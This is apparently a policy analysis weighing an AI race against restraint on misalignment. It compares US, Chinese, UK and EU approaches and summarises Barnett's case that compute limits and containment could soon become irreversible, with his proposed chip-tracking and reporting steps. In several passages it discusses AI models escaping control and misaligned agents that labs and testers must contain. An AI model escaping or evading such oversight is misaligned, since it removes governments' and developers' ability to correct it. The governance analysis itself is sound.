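The two aims might also differ in how much risk they allow. Hendrycks and his co-authors recount that Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a chance above 10% of losing control. The contrast is useful even though the Compton story comes from a 1959 magazine article and may be embellished.

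Whether the American lead over China is long enough depends on how long it takes to make a new model safe. Trump has put the lead at a year or more, while the researchers behind the superintelligence treaty estimated about six months. Either would be plenty if the safety work took three months, but neither would help much if it took ten years. Researchers have no theory of alignment good enough to tell which of those times is closer to the truth.

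Someone then has to use the lead to slow down. In September 2026 Trump was confident of America's lead and still refused to slow down, as one would expect of a leader who wanted the lead for its own sake. The pauses that year came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much closer to their nearest competitors than America is to China.

Finally, rivals need a way to verify each other's restraint. Watching from outside may be enough to detect an enormous secret project, as Katzke and Futerman hope, but not to check whether a facility that both governments already know about is complying with a training limit.

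Racing for AI and guarding against it fit together well if misalignment is unlikely or quick to fix, and the leader has a long lead and has bound itself to use it for safety work. They conflict if misalignment is likely and hard to fix, because every month saved by racing reduces the time available for that work. Verification matters most in this second case, since both sides could stop if each could check that the other had.

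### Four governments compared

| | Rank of AI | Mobilisation | Attention to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very high: a task force reports to the president | Low by the state, very high private spending | Growing since September 2026, mostly through voluntary promises |
| China | Very high: Xi Jinping and the five-year plan | Medium: state spending perhaps near 0.3% of output, but no single goal | Clear in speeches and guidance, weak in binding rules |
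| United Kingdom | High, mainly for growth | Low: under 0.02% of output a year for the AI plan | High in testing and research, absent from law |
| European Union | High, but alongside regulation | Low: most of the announced money is private | Moderate: legal duties for developers, with little enforcement so far |

The contradiction is sharpest in the United States. The administration says it can't afford to come second, yet it has loosened its export controls on chips, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing either. It asks companies to watch their models' alignment, while the Pentagon puts speed first. Its main argument for leading is that a leader can manage the dangers, but it has resisted the rules that would make American companies manage them.

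China promises that AI will always remain under human control, but it also wants AI agents and smart devices in use almost everywhere by 2030. Its companies publish strong models that nobody can take back once they are released. But Rendall and his co-authors find no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They blame much of the talk of a race on American technology companies, which stand to gain from favourable policies, and warn that this talk could push China into one.

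Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But neither Trump nor Xi has offered to give up anything in return for the other's restraint, at that meeting or in Shenzhen.

As AISI gets better at finding misaligned agents, Britain's lack of power to stop them becomes more obvious. The European Union has legal powers over developers but less expertise than Britain in testing their models. It is also building more computing capacity to reduce its dependence on American AI, which will increase the number of places where someone must keep agents under control.

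### Delays that governments have accepted

The closest a government has come to giving up speed for safety was in June 2026, when the US government delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI during what it calls a race. There is no sign that this hurt America's position. But officials were worried about misuse, neither company had to stop training, and the delays did not restrict AI agents inside the labs.

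The European Union and China also accept that their AI rules cause some delays, but fear that a model might escape control is not their main reason.

No government is publicly known to have delayed the training of a frontier model because it might be misaligned. One may have done so quietly, since the White House has often preferred private requests to published orders.

The Apollo programme shows that a government can accept a long delay during a race. After the 1967 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months and still landed people on the Moon before the Soviet Union could. However, NASA's engineers had a clear fault to fix, and an AI regulator may not.

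### Whether restraint can wait

Supporters of a race tend to favour getting ahead now and slowing down once the danger is plain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to slow down by then. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and bases his account of what restraint would require on its proposed treaty. He lists 15 developments that could make such restraint unachievable, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and only four reversible.

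Better training methods are almost irreversible. They are estimated to cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train today could be trained within the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in about 13 months at the faster one. After that, the limit would no longer stop anyone from training it.

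It is also much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being built than to contain it afterwards. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. A government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that none was left.

Racing speeds up most of these changes, because it puts more chips in more places and rewards developers for automating their own research. Barnett adds that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so he advises governments to act early. This reasoning has a weakness, since an unknown deadline could justify almost any restriction at any time. It is much more persuasive for the modest steps he proposes now, none of which would stop a training run:

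- Record where advanced chips are, and build tamper-resistant location checks into new ones.
- Encourage small buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead of owning them.
- Keep the equipment for making advanced chips in few countries.
- Pay for research on how to tell from outside whether chips are training a model or running one.
- Require developers to report their models' abilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers.
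- Exchange information with rival governments about data centres and progress in AI.

Barnett describes the costs as "relatively small" but gives no figures, and they probably vary widely between measures. Reporting rules and information exchanges mainly take officials' time. Research on monitoring would need funding, though little compared with what companies spend on chips. Location checks would burden chip designers such as Nvidia and might put off foreign customers. Renting chips instead of owning them would make universities and start-ups more dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

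Keeping chip-making concentrated has the biggest drawbacks of these steps. It would leave much of the world relying on factories in Taiwan, which China claims, and it conflicts with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want more chip factories in the United States because a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, which is also why Barnett's plan is risky.

The other steps are compatible with racing. A government that plans to race now and slow down later has more reason than most to take them, because its plan fails if it can't slow down when it reaches the dangerous stage.
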